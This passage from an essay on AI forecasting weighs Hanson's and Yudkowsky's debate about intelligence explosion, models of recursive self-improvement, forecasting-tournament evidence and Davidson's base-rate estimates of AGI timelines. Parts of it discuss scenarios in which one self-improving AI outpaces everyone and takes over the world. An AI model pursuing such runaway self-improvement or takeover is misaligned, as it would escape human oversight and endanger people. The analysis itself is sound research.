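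The same paper describes a conversation between Yudkowsky and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, apparently in 2001. Kurzweil had drawn a graph of the computing power that $1,000 would buy, with a single curve rising to the equivalent of one human brain, then a thousand, then a billion. Yudkowsky asked why the curve should keep its shape once there were minds with a billion times as much computing power. Kurzweil replied that such minds were what would keep Moore's law going. He assumed that the curve would hold and that the machines would do whatever was needed to sustain it, whereas Yudkowsky thought the curve depended on the engineers and so had to change if they did.

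### Engineers who think a million times faster

Moore's law was also the main example in the 2008 post. The process behind the trend includes the thinking of human engineers, whose brains ran at the same speed throughout the period observed. Yudkowsky asked what would happen if better-designed minds, thinking a million times faster, took over the work. He answered that progress ought to speed up, and said he would be "downright indignant" if it slowed down instead.

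Yudkowsky based the figure of a million on the speed of neurons, which fire about 2 to 200 times a second and carry signals at less than a millionth of the speed of light. He inferred that it should be physically possible to run the same kind of thinking at least a million times faster. At that speed, a mind would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds and get through the time from Socrates's birth to Alan Turing's death in about 21 hours. Yudkowsky found it hard to believe that such minds would still need eighteen months to produce the next generation of chips.

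But Yudkowsky would not say how much faster progress would be. In 2008 he did not even predict an exponential curve, because he allowed that computing power might shoot up to the limits of physics and then stop. The following illustration, which is not Yudkowsky's, shows why the direction of the change can be predicted with much more confidence than its size.

Suppose thinking takes up a share *a* of the time needed to develop a chip, and the rest goes on building equipment and waiting for experiments. If thinking becomes *k* times faster and nothing else changes, a project that took one unit of time now takes (1 − *a*) + *a*/*k*. The whole project therefore goes faster by a factor of

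1 / ((1 − *a*) + *a*/*k*).

| Share of time spent thinking (*a*) | Total speed-up, thinking 10 times faster | Total speed-up, thinking a million times faster | What an 18-month doubling time becomes in the million-fold case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | 9 months |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 10 | 55 days |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | about 100 | 5.5 days |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000,000 | 47 seconds |

If *a* is above zero and *k* is above one, the result is greater than one, so the forecaster can be confident of a speed-up while knowing almost nothing about either number. The speed-up could be anywhere from twofold to a millionfold, depending mostly on *a*, which nobody has measured for work by minds of this kind. A better estimate of *k* would hardly help, because if thinking takes half the time, making it a million times faster achieves little more than making it ten times faster.

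The evidence about *a* differs between fields. Yudkowsky noted that faster thinking would do little for particle physics, where researchers wait years for accelerators, and that astronomers who thought twice as fast might still be limited by telescope time. Mathematics, by contrast, requires almost nothing but thought. Most laboratories close at night so that researchers can sleep, which he took as a sign that equipment isn't the bottleneck. The closures do show that researchers' time is scarce. But researchers spend much of that time working with their hands, which faster thinking would not speed up, so the closures don't show that *a* is close to one.

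He also expected *a* to change. If slow equipment became the bottleneck, a sensible investor would put money into faster equipment. But he accepted that the time needed to build it might limit how fast an AI could improve.

A more serious objection is that chips might become harder to improve. Kurzweil had suggested in the same conversation that the difficulty might rise as fast as the machines' ability, which would leave the old curve intact. Yudkowsky saw no reason why the two should match. He thought it would be a strange coincidence if chips suddenly became much harder to design just when AI began to design them, which is a good answer for a sudden million-fold change.

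The argument is less convincing if AI adds to chip research gradually. Engineers already needed computers to design chips with billions of transistors, and Intel's research spending had grown exponentially. The engineers' tools had therefore been improving and their numbers growing for decades, yet Moore's law had continued at about its usual pace, apparently because rising difficulty offset the extra effort. If AI added to that effort bit by bit, rising difficulty could offset much of its contribution too, and the direction of the trend would be harder to predict.

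Yudkowsky also gave an equally naive extrapolation in the other direction. If researchers run on the computers they design, the first doubling of speed takes 18 months, the next 9, the next 4.5, and so on, so computers become infinitely fast after 36 months. He did not believe the figure or even the shape of the curve, but he took the calculation as a sound hint that research should go considerably faster once researchers could use their results to speed up their own thinking. By 2013 he no longer expected faster hardware to matter much in practice, and he kept the example mainly because faster minds are easier to imagine than smarter ones.

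### Deciding that support is lopsided

The chip example supports a confident answer because the question is narrow: whether research would speed up or slow down once faster minds had replaced the engineers. Each further claim, such as that one company would own these minds or that nobody would stop it, would need its own arguments that strongly favor it. Hanson's warning about accumulating error applies fully to such chains of claims. The weak inside view is therefore safest when the causal story is short, and confidence in a short story doesn't justify the same confidence in a longer one.

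Yudkowsky also tried to show that Hanson's forecasts were too low, without estimating by how much. Hanson had mainly modeled an economy that could copy human-level minds cheaply. The owners of the computing power might instead use it to run fewer minds that were faster, larger or better designed. They would choose whichever option paid best, so a model that leaves out these alternatives will tend to understate growth. Hanson, who read a draft, replied that leaving a factor out of a model doesn't mean considering it negligible, and that modelers usually have no choice. Both points are fair. Adding an option can't make the best available investment worse, but it may make it only slightly better, and other parts of the model may err in the opposite direction.

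His ranking of the options needed more evidence. He thought extra minds would add least, faster or larger minds more, and better-designed minds most. To support the claim that extra minds add little, he described a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat more than 50,000 people who voted on their moves over the internet. He later noted that this was weaker evidence than he had thought, because Kasparov had apparently been reading the team's online discussions during the game.

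The forecaster who judges whether support is lopsided often already believes the conclusion. They can easily dismiss accounts that point the other way as implausible, then report that nearly all the plausible ones agree. Strong confidence doesn't help. The students in the planning fallacy studies also reasoned from a causal story, their own plan, and were much surer of finishing on time than they should have been. Yudkowsky acknowledged this danger in his own case in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, writing that if a trustworthy-looking model showed that AI would not improve explosively, he probably couldn't stop himself from expecting to find a mistake in it. He said he would try to be equally skeptical of the parts he liked, and that colleagues with weaker prior beliefs could check him.

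Forecasters can partly guard against their own preferences by letting opponents supply some of the accounts. If the predicted direction holds even under the opponents' assumptions, those preferences matter less. The claim about engineers who think a million times faster probably passes this test, because if difficulty rose to match their speed, as Kurzweil suggests, progress would stay at its old pace rather than slow down. The claims about self-improving AI pass the test less easily.

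Past results would be a better safeguard. In the 2008 post, Yudkowsky wondered how the two methods had done when one forecaster extended a trend despite a change in its causes and another argued from the causes that it would change direction. He couldn't think of a historical example, though he allowed that he might not know enough history. The Phillips curve looks like a candidate, but it would support the weak inside view only if someone had forecast the shift. Yudkowsky also asked Hanson how surprised he would be if the series of growth modes did not continue. Hanson, who thought there was a substantial chance of that, was far less committed to his trend than Yudkowsky was to his claim about faster engineers.

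### Recursive self-improvement

In a comment on the post, Hanson asked Yudkowsky to reveal the analysis behind a different forecast, that hand-coded AI (AI that people program instead of copying from a brain) was likely within a few decades and likely to take the form of one machine suddenly able to take over the world. The chip example supports neither claim, because it gives no evidence about when such minds will exist, and a faster pace of research could be spread among many companies.

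Yudkowsky replied that the idea came from the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design a still better machine, leading to an "intelligence explosion." Hanson answered that earlier descriptions were vague by the standards of research on economic growth, and asked for the best available version to criticize. When he received none, he summarized the argument himself. His summary was that a machine can rewrite all of its own code, while people mostly change themselves only by thinking new thoughts. The machine would improve faster as it got smarter, so it would have to grow faster than a human brain, and whatever grows faster eventually wins. If the difference were large enough, the machine could go from below human level to overwhelming power within days.

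Hanson's summary contains the main steps but leaves out why Yudkowsky thought history was no guide. Yudkowsky had given his reason in June 2008. He described both evolution and human thought as "optimization", the ability to find the very few arrangements that meet some goal among a huge number that don't. Almost no random assembly of a car's parts would carry anyone anywhere, so a working car is evidence of a great deal of optimization. He argued that the process that does the optimizing had so far stayed nearly fixed while its products improved. For example, the cats that natural selection produced did not redesign it, and scientists build on earlier discoveries with the same kind of brain as the first farmers. The rare exceptions, such as sexual reproduction and the invention of science, slightly improved the process itself, and each began a period of faster change.

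An AI that could rewrite everything about how it thinks would have no fixed part. Yudkowsky called this folding the graph in on itself. In his example, a graph of a wheelbarrow's position over time is a straight line if someone pushes it at constant speed, but an exponential curve if its speed is proportional to the distance it has already gone. He thought the only comparable event had been the appearance of the first self-copying molecule.

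Yudkowsky contrasted self-improving AI with drugs that each added five points to people's IQ. The drugs would barely change the fixed part, so he could believe that the economy would then double in about seven years. With self-improving AI, he thought growth would not be limited even to doubling every month. He complained that Hanson's method gave the same answer for both. Hanson replied that his estimate was unconditional, meaning that it described what to expect without knowing which innovation would come next, and that he had not said every possible innovation would produce the same growth rate. This answers the complaint, because an average over many possibilities can be reasonable even if it fits none of them. It also means that anyone who knows which innovation is coming has a reason to depart from the average. By his own method, Yudkowsky should not have given a figure like seven years.

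### Flat or explosive

In a reply to Hanson's summary, Yudkowsky made the bolder claim that a self-improving AI would follow either a flat curve, if it was below some threshold, or an explosive one, if it was above. A later summary of his December 2008 post *Recursive Self-Improvement* describes the likelihood of progress at anything like a human pace as "unbelievably low".

An optimizing compiler, a program that rewrites other programs to make them run faster, shows how the curve can be flat. When run on its own code, it produces a faster copy of itself. But the faster copy would make the same changes, so a second round gains nothing. Yudkowsky thought that most AIs would likewise stall, because they could not understand themselves well enough to make useful changes.

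Yudkowsky gave a more exact definition of recursion in the comments on another post, *Sustained Strong Recursion*. Adding recursion means taking a process whose output depends on time, y = F(t), and making its rate of change depend on its own output, dy/dt = F(y). For the wheelbarrow, F is a straight line and the result is exponential growth. Someone, evidently Hanson, replied that it is an open question which AIs would behave like this. He also objected that Yudkowsky could not call Engelbart's team "not recursive enough" if recursion, as he had just defined it, is something a process either has or lacks.

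The standard equation for this kind of feedback makes the claim easier to test. Let *I* be the ability of the AI and *t* the time, and suppose that

dI/dt = cIᵇ,

where *c* is a positive constant and *b* measures how strongly greater ability speeds up further improvement. When *b* is below 1, doubling the AI's ability less than doubles its rate of improvement. Ability keeps growing, but by a falling percentage each year. With *b* = 0.5, for example, it eventually grows with the square of time. When *b* is exactly 1, the percentage stays constant and growth is exponential. When *b* is above 1, the percentage rises and the equation reaches infinity at a definite date. If ability starts at 1, that date is t = 1/((b − 1)c).

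In the table, ability starts at 1 and *c* is also 1.

| Time | *b* = 0.9 | *b* = 1 | *b* = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 58 | 148 | 1,024 |
| 9 | 613 | 8,103 | 10 billion |
| 10 | 1,024 | 22,026 | infinite |

The equation partly supports Yudkowsky. Economists call exponential growth a "knife-edge" because it requires *b* to be exactly 1, and on either side of that value the curves eventually move far apart. But none of these curves is flat. With *b* = 0.9, ability grows a thousandfold in the time shown, while its percentage growth rate only halves. An AI like this would neither stall nor explode for a long time. To get a flat curve, Yudkowsky must also assume that an AI below some level of ability can't improve itself at all. That is true of a compiler, but the equation doesn't imply it for AI in general. His claim also concerned an AI working without outside help,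 and a system that people and AI improve together could progress steadily even if the AI alone would stall.

The early rows also show why the matter would be hard to settle by measurement. At time 1 the three curves differ by about 10%, which an imprecise measure of ability could easily hide.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) finds another problem with the equation, which treats improvement as continuous. Each round takes time, because an AI has to design a successor and someone or something then has to build or train it. If every round takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number can happen before any given date, so ability can't become infinite however much each round adds. Growth can still be faster than exponential, and the paper considers this the default form of explosive growth. Ability could become infinite only if the rounds shortened so quickly that infinitely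 many fit into a finite time. This seems very unlikely when it takes months to design a better way of training a model and decades to develop a successor to today's chip-making machines.

This weakens the idea that only two outcomes are likely, but it doesn't refute Yudkowsky, since nobody in the debate needed a literal infinity. If the rounds shorten and then reach a minimum, growth may speed up for a while and then settle into a new, steeper exponential. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that even a tenfold speed-up that left the shape of the curve unchanged would bring a decade of progress every year. That could be dangerous even if it weren't mathematically explosive.

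Measured returns over a limited range can't prove that an explosion is coming or rule one out unless the forecaster makes strong assumptions about the shape of the whole curve, because returns might be high now and fall later, or the reverse. Yudkowsky meant his choice between flat and explosive outcomes to follow from lopsided support, but ordinary values of *b* produce other outcomes, so the support isn't lopsided on this question. The more modest claim, that AI which improves AI will speed up progress compared with people working alone, depends much less on the equation.

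### Returns on reinvested thinking

In 2013 Yudkowsky restated the argument as a question about investment. If a mind uses its thinking to make minds faster, larger or better designed, how much additional thinking does it get back? He called the answer the return on cognitive reinvestment and described it using *k*, a number from nuclear physics. In a pile of uranium, *k* is the average number of new neutrons that result from each neutron. (This *k* is unrelated to the speed of thought above.) The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1.

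In the simplest version of the model for AI, an improvement of size 1 makes possible another of size *k*, then one of size *k*², and so on. The improvements add up to 2 if *k* is 0.5 and to 10 if *k* is 0.9. If *k* is 1 or more, their total has no limit. This model does produce something like the choice between flat and explosive progress, because the process stops when *k* is below 1.

The physicist Enrico Fermi's first working pile, at Chicago in 1942, had a *k* of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. It grew this slowly because it depended on the 0.6% of neutrons that emerge after a delay. If *k* had been 1.0006 without counting those neutrons, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. The same return per round can therefore produce growth more than a thousand times faster if the rounds are shorter. Yudkowsky thought an AI could avoid long delays by improving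 its own software or renting more computers, without waiting for new chip factories.

He described three possible outcomes:

- An "intelligence fizzle", with *k* below 1. Ever larger investments bring ever smaller gains, and a machine as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann might not be worth its cost.
- An "intelligence combustion", with *k* slightly above 1. Many AIs gradually join the world economy, and growth speeds up over a period that gives people some chance to react. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, who had not confirmed it.
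- An "intelligence explosion", with *k* well above 1 and short rounds. One AI improves itself far beyond human ability before anyone else can catch up.

The historical evidence is mixed. A fixed chess program needs exponentially more computing power to gain rating points at a steady rate, which looks like diminishing returns. But better programs also raised ratings greatly. Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997, had a rating of about 2,700, while a later program called Deep Rybka 3 reached 3,202 with a fifth of the computing power. Yudkowsky warned against picking whichever curve suits the conclusion. All the observations are true, so a good causal model should account for all of them.

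Yudkowsky relied most on human evolution. The human brain is only about four times as large as a chimpanzee's, and evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it had taken to get from the earlier *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. If natural selection, which has no foresight, could keep improving intelligence without slowing down, he expected an intelligent designer could too.

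This is decent evidence against the view that each step up in intelligence requires exponentially more hardware or effort, but much weaker evidence for an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky called his account of the fossil record greatly oversimplified, and he accepted that evolution and engineers almost certainly face different difficulties. There is also a selection effect, because planets where intelligence was too difficult to evolve have nobody on them to notice. Much of the human advantage over chimpanzees may have come from language, which lets people accumulate knowledge, and an AI that learns from human writing already has that benefit. Yudkowsky replied that humanity was unlikely to have crossed every such threshold already, since people can't copy their skills directly into one another or rewrite their own brains. That is plausible, but nobody has yet seen anything cross a further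 threshold.

### Untested concepts

Hanson's most fundamental objection was to the concepts Yudkowsky used. Hanson took his own from economists who study growth, and said that thousands of researchers had checked them over decades. Yudkowsky relied on ideas such as optimization power, which he had largely worked out himself and which few other people had applied to anything. In a post that Yudkowsky later quoted, Hanson said that it was "way too easy" to invent new theories and concepts. He argued that people should show that a concept is useful on familiar subjects, where they can check the results, before applying it to the distant future.

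Yudkowsky answered that a well-tested concept can still fail when its causes change, as the Phillips curve did. Forecasters need concepts that they can measure and that will stay valid when minds become faster and better designed. These requirements conflict because the things people have measured for longest, such as economic output and the number of transistors on a chip, are results of human thinking.

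Each man was right about the other's weak point, but Yudkowsky had the greater burden of proof because he was proposing something new. He could have tested his concepts on familiar subjects. He suggested, for instance, that others model progress in chess programs as a result of computing power and engineering time. Such a model could have shown whether his concepts predicted anything that simpler ones did not.

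*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* suggests that each side first turn its views into explicit growth curves and say which ones past observations rule out. Researchers would then put the competing curves into a common framework and, in the most ambitious stage, weigh them all against the evidence to calculate what to expect. Support for an answer would be lopsided if "nearly all causal models" that fit the past produced it without special adjustments. This is a much better standard than one person's sense of what is plausible, since critics could examine the list of models and add to it.

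Yudkowsky expected even a finished model to give firm answers to only a few yes-or-no questions, and he did not expect it to give a date. He believed one of the answers would be that AI would improve itself explosively. But he described building the model as an open problem that might take several researchers and serious funding, and he thought early attempts would probably give no clear answer. Five years after Hanson had asked for the analysis behind the forecast, Yudkowsky had given him a much fuller argument and a plan for the model, but had not built it.

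## The case for combining base rates with causal reasoning

A forecaster can use both Hanson's method and Yudkowsky's. Kahneman advises adjusting a base rate for facts about the particular case, and those can include facts about causes.

When good records exist, a forecaster can calculate how far to adjust the base rate. Suppose that 10% of coalition governments fall in any given year, and that one of them has just lost a partner. If governments that are about to fall are three times as likely to have lost a partner as governments that survive, the odds rise from 1:9 to 3:9, which is a probability of 25%. The base rate still matters a great deal, because if only 1% of such governments fell each year, the same news would raise the chance to about 3%. For advanced AI, there are no records from which to calculate either the base rate or the size of the adjustment, so the forecaster has to judge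 both.

### What forecasting tournaments found

The best evidence for combining base rates with causal reasoning comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournaments, which Kokotajlo (2019) reviewed in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. In the first tournament, which ran from 1987 to 2003, many experts did worse than chance, and all of them did worse than simple rules such as extending the recent trend in each case. Experts who explained everything with one big idea were less accurate than those who drew on many smaller ones.

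IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a much larger tournament from 2011 to 2015. Five teams and a control group gave probabilities for hundreds of questions, such as whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill anyone in 2013. The organizers picked questions for which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%. They scored the answers by the squared distance between forecast and outcome, so lower scores were better. Someone who always says 80% and is right 80% of the time scores 0.32, about average for the tournament, while doing the same at 93% gives 0.13, close to the scores of the best individuals.

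Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers. The team beat the control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. But most of what it did had little to do with base rates. In *Forecasting tournaments* (2014), Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues credit the victory to training, teams and prediction markets that rewarded careful thinking, grouping the best forecasters into elite teams, and better formulas for combining forecasts.

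The training taught forecasters to look for comparison classes and base rates, along with several other skills. It took less than an hour, and the project gave it to randomly selected volunteers. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that it improved accuracy by 6 to 11% over the control condition in all four years. That is a good improvement for such short training, but Chang and colleagues left it to later work to determine which parts helped.

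The project asked trained forecasters to note which of its principles they had used in each forecast, and only the use of comparison classes was associated with significantly better accuracy. This could be because base rates help, or because questions with an obvious comparison class are easier. In a companion list to Kokotajlo's review, AI Impacts ranked fifteen things associated with good forecasting by importance and confidence combined. Past accuracy on similar questions came first, and the outside view came only twelfth.

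Tetlock himself advises forecasters to begin with the outside view and adjust with the inside view. He also tells them to look for causes that pull in opposite directions and to compare several causal accounts. He thinks people with one big theory are useful because they work out detailed models, which more skeptical forecasters can weigh against one another. On this advice, forecasters should consider an argument like Yudkowsky's but shouldn't base their forecast on it alone.

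Nearly all the questions behind these findings concerned events less than a year away. Within that range, the project's "superforecasters", the top 2% of its volunteers, were more accurate 300 days ahead than ordinary forecasters were 100 days ahead. According to Kokotajlo, political events seem somewhat predictable up to two years ahead and much less so at five, ten or twenty. He still expected the good habits to carry over to AI, since people who forecast well on some subjects also did well on quite different ones. That is a reason to copy the habits, but it doesn't show how accurate they would make a forecast about something unprecedented that may be decades away.

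### Several base rates instead of one

Forecasters of AI lack the kind of widely accepted comparison class that Tetlock's volunteers could often find. Yudkowsky complained that everyone who took the outside view seemed to choose a different class and get a different answer. He also thought that answers such as Hanson's range for the next doubling time were more specific than anyone's knowledge justified.

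Muehlhauser (2013), in *Model Combination and Adjustment*, responded to both complaints by proposing that forecasters use several reference classes at once. They would weight each class by its relevance, combine the results, and then adjust the answer if they knew something about the causes that the classes left out. He suggested saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view" as a reminder that there is always more than one. Kokotajlo later proposed dropping the term "outside view" altogether.

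Muehlhauser's example is choosing a restaurant in an unfamiliar city. The diner combines predictions based on online reviews, a friend's opinion and their own usual taste in food. Just before dinner, someone offers the diner a fruit containing miraculin, a molecule that makes sour food taste sweet for about an hour. The earlier predictions didn't include this information, so the diner should depart from them. The diner can do this safely because scientists understand what miraculin does and it will clearly affect this meal.

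Computer chips are a harder case. For decades, the speed at which chips carried out one instruction after another rose steadily, through several changes in the underlying technology. Around 2004 it stopped rising, because smaller transistors leaked current and produced too much heat. Muehlhauser presented this as a success for reasoning from causes, but a reader suspected hindsight and asked whether anyone had predicted it. A researcher working for Muehlhauser then checked the semiconductor industry's forecasts and reported in the comments that engineers had identified the problems years earlier and had warned, quite accurately, that progress might stall between 2003 and 2005. The researcher found nobody who had said that it definitely would. The industry's tables, which it described as targets, continued to show much faster chips until the 2007 edition.

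In 2008, Yudkowsky could not think of a historical test of the two methods, and this comes close to one. The causes were a useful warning, and anyone who ignored them and extended the curve would have been badly wrong. But the engineers hoped to solve the problems, as they had solved earlier ones, so a cautious forecaster in 2000 should have put some weight on both the trend and the warning.

Choosing the weights is the difficult part. Muehlhauser deliberately wrote "combination" rather than "averaging", and a reader explained the distinction using research on machine learning. The usual statistical way to average models assumes that exactly one of them is correct. As data accumulate, it shifts nearly all the weight to a single model, even if a mixture would predict better. Methods that look for the best mixture did better in tests, but they learn their weights from many cases with known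 outcomes, and a forecaster of advanced AI has no such cases.

Holden Karnofsky described a similar approach, which he called "cluster thinking", on the GiveWell blog. It involves weighing many perspectives by how robust each seems, and often requiring more evidence for those with stranger practical implications. This protects people from acting on a clever argument with a hidden mistake, but it also makes them slow to accept that something really is new, as Yudkowsky argued AI was.

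### A base rate for advanced AI

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, tried to work out what base rates alone imply about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021). He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any mental task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began. Each year this person hears only how much effort and computing power the field is using, and that it has not yet produced AGI. Davidson asked what probability this person should give to AGI being developed by the end of 2036.

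The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a simple rule. After *n* failures and no successes, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is 1/(*n* + 2). If each year of AI research counts as an attempt, there were 64 failures by the end of 2020. The chance of success is then 1 in 66 for the following year and about 20% over the next 16 years. But the same rule would have given a 50% chance of success in the first year of AI research and a 91% chance within ten years, which is too high for such an ambitious project.

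Davidson therefore let the forecaster choose the first-year chance. If it is 1/*N*, then in his preferred version of the rule the chance after *n* failed years is 1/(*N* + *n*). Laplace's rule is the special case in which *N* is 2. With a first-year chance of 1 in 300, the chance after 64 failures is 1 in 364, then 1 in 365 the year after, and so on. The chance of 16 further failures is

(363/364) × (364/365) × … × (378/379) = 363/379,

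which leaves a 4.2% chance of success by the end of 2036, the figure Davidson gives. The table applies the same rule to other starting points.

| First-year chance | Chance of success in the first 16 years of research | Chance of success in 16 years that follow 64 years of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 94% | 20% |
| 1 in 50 | 25% | 12% |
| 1 in 100 | 14% | 8.9% |
| 1 in 300 | 5.1% | 4.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 1.5% |

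Sixty-four years of failure to produce AGI greatly reduce the estimate of someone who expected quick success, but barely change that of someone who expected a long wait. By Davidson's rule, this record can't bring the chance of AGI much below 5%, though people sometimes argue from it that AGI must be far off. Anyone with a lower figure must have started with a very low first-year chance or be relying on other evidence.

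The result therefore depends mainly on the first-year chance, and Davidson used four reference classes to choose it.

| Reference class | First-year chance it suggests | How informative Davidson found it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | About 1 in 300, or 1 in 50 on an optimistic view | Most |
| Technologies with a large impact that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1 in 100 | Weakly |
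| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1 in 130 | Somewhat |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 | Least |

For the first class, Davidson listed 11 successful efforts, which took a median of 75 years, and lowered the estimate because the list leaves out failures. The second class is a check against high estimates, because if every project in it had a high yearly chance of success, the method would predict far more transformative inventions per decade than anyone expects. The third relies on only two developments in history that are assumed to be comparable to AGI. The mathematical conjectures have the best data, but proving a theorem is not much like building AGI. Davidson called all of these arguments "fairly weak" and thought that reasonable people could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. He favored a yearly chance between 1 in 1,000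 and 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as his single best figure.

Counting calendar years ignores how much effort goes into research. The number of AI researchers was growing by about 11% a year, while US research as a whole had grown by about 4.3%. Davidson assumed that each 1% increase in the total work done so far has the same unknown chance of producing AGI, so each year of AI research counts as roughly two and a half ordinary years. The 64 years then count as about 160 failed attempts and the next 16 as 40 new ones, which raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4% to 8%. Counting increases in computing power instead gave about 15%, partly because he expected spending on it to grow quickly. Some of his calculations for computing power also used biological anchors, which are comparisons with the brain and with evolution, so they go beyond a pure outside view.

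He then combined the three ways of counting, giving each an initial weight of 30% and keeping 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible. He updated these weights to reflect that AGI had not been built by 2020, which counts most against the version that gave it the highest probability by then. The resulting probability of AGI was about 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. More cautious choices gave 1% by 2036, and more aggressive ones gave 18%. Davidson said the initial weights were "set using intuition" and offered an online tool in which readers could enter their own.

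A reader of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a summary of the work, objected that it makes no sense to speak of a "first trial" with a definite chance of success, and called the method useless. AI research isn't a series of lottery draws, but Davidson had already tested a model in which researchers must complete several steps in order. When this model and the lottery model gave the same chance of success within 100 years, their yearly chances agreed to within a factor of two after a few decades. The lottery assumption is therefore less of a problem than the choice of inputs.

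AGI in Davidson's sense had not arrived by the end of 2025. He had already calculated that this would lower his central estimate for 2036 to 4.6%, partly because fewer years would remain. The model counts 2021 to 2025 as further years of failure, even though AI improved greatly, because by design it has no input for what AI can do. Davidson said that the model leaves out what some people would consider the most important evidence, and he intended its output as a starting point.

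Davidson's calculation is useful because it shows how strong the evidence for a higher probability must be. To move from 4.6% to 50%, a forecaster would need evidence about 20 times as likely to appear if AGI will arrive by 2036 as if it won't. Recent progress may be that strong, but someone who thinks so has to defend the claim with an account of what drives progress, or with a trend and a reason to expect it to last.

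### A weighted forecast from 2026

The blogger Scott Alexander gave such a forecast in *My AI Opinions* (June 2026). He defined AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, which is probably an easier target than Davidson's. He put the chance of AGI at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045, assuming no catastrophe such as a nuclear war and no international pause on AI research.

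Alexander started from the length of task that AI can complete, which has been growing exponentially and would reach human level near the early end of his range. He then adjusted for causes that could change the date. AI that speeds up AI research could bring it forward, while a shortage of computing power around 2028, or some basic weakness in how present systems learn and remember, could push it back.

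That leaves 25% for dates after 2045 or never. Alexander said this left room for being "fundamentally wrong about everything", for a general expectation that dramatic things don't happen, and for the outside view taken in work such as "AI as Normal Technology". He also admitted choosing later dates than some of the forecasters he trusts, partly for "cowardly Outside View reasons". None of these reasons involves a calculated base rate, and he didn't say how much of the 25% came from each, so a critic can't check whether he gave the outside view too much or too little weight.

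Alexander came closer to Tetlock's advice on a different question, how long AI would take to do half of knowledge work once it could do 90% of it. Personal computers took about 20 years to spread to most jobs after becoming invaluable for those jobs. AI has so far spread faster than computers did by nearly every measure, so he shortened his median estimate to 10 years. AI might shorten the wait further by handling its own installation and training its users, and regulation might lengthen it. A reader can dispute each step, from the choice of computers as the comparison to the size of the adjustment, but the estimate rests on a very small reference class of one earlier technology.

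### Who chooses the weights

Kokotajlo's 2019 review urged people to use the outside view more, but he later criticized how they were using it. *Taboo "Outside View"* (Kokotajlo, 2021) describes forecasters who make some estimates with outside-view methods and some with inside-view methods, then average them with weights chosen by intuition. He wrote that this "is not Tetlock's advice" and was not the lesson of the tournaments, and admitted that he had sometimes done it himself. The tournaments supported the use of real reference classes. In his experience, people now applied the term "outside view" to vaguer things, such as a feeling that a claim sounds like science fiction, and so gave them the credibility of the research.

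The forecast depends on how much weight each method gets. Suppose the base rate gives a 5% chance of AGI by some date and a causal model gives 60%. A forecaster who gives the causal model a weight of 20% gets 16%, one who gives it 50% gets about 33%, and one who gives it 80% gets 49%. All three accept the same evidence about AI and disagree only about how far to trust each method, and nobody has a record that could show which of them is right. Tetlock could find out who forecast well because his volunteers answered hundreds of questions whose outcomes were soon known. AGI will arrive at most once, and a single outcome would provide little evidence about whether 16% or 49% was the better forecast.

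But forecasters can't avoid intuition by refusing to combine the methods. Someone who relies only on the base rate gives the causal model a weight of zero, which is also a judgment. Choosing a base rate takes judgment too. As one reader commented on *Outside view as the main debiasing technique*, people need some model of a thing before deciding which class it belongs to. Davidson needed such a model to decide that mathematical conjectures were a poor guide to AGI. Yudkowsky also needed judgment to decide which causal stories were plausible enough to count.

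Yudkowsky could answer that he avoids the problem by giving only a direction and no probability. But a government or funder deciding how much to spend on preparing for AGI needs at least a rough idea of how likely it is to arrive soon. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) recommend stating beliefs as probabilities even when no reference class exists, because policy decisions depend on such beliefs anyway. Writing the probability down lets other people see and challenge the assumption, though it doesn't make the probability accurate.

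The reply shows that everyone weights the methods somehow, but neither it nor the tournaments give a reason to trust any particular set of weights. Davidson suggested testing his method by collecting the technologies that people in 1920 expected to matter most in the twentieth century and checking whether it would have given them reasonable probabilities. The test would cover dozens of inventions that were new at the time, over decades instead of months. Until someone does it, forecasters can at least report how their answer changes under different weights. A conclusion that holds under nearly all reasonable weights has something like the lopsided support that Yudkowsky asked for, while one that needs a particular weight mostly reflects the forecaster's intuition.

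## Which past cases are similar enough to count

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this on a mailing list in October 2005, three years before their blog debate. Yudkowsky (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, held that an outside view needs data close to independent and identically distributed, with each case a separate draw from one unchanging source. Kahneman's textbook team had roughly this kind of data, because other teams writing a curriculum were obviously the right comparison. No comparison was as obvious for AI, so Yudkowsky concluded that there was no outside view of when it would arrive.

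Hanson (2005) replied in the same thread that Kahneman and Lovallo had never asked for such close similarity. He suggested a reference class for even the strangest forecasts, consisting of all the times someone predicted an event and said that nothing else was like it. Researchers could count how many of those events happened and how long they took.

Yudkowsky objected that Hanson had chosen this class after framing the question, when he already had some idea of how the count would come out. Nobody had a ready-made list of such predictions, so whoever collected them would tend to remember the successes or the failures, depending on what they wanted to show. Hanson agreed that people can bias a result by choosing their data, but he thought the inside view was so often bad that "even a crude outside view is typically a big improvement". He cited simple linear formulas as evidence, since they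 often predict better than experts. That comparison comes from judgments that people make repeatedly, so it doesn't show how crude an outside view can get before it stops helping.

### Draws from one barrel

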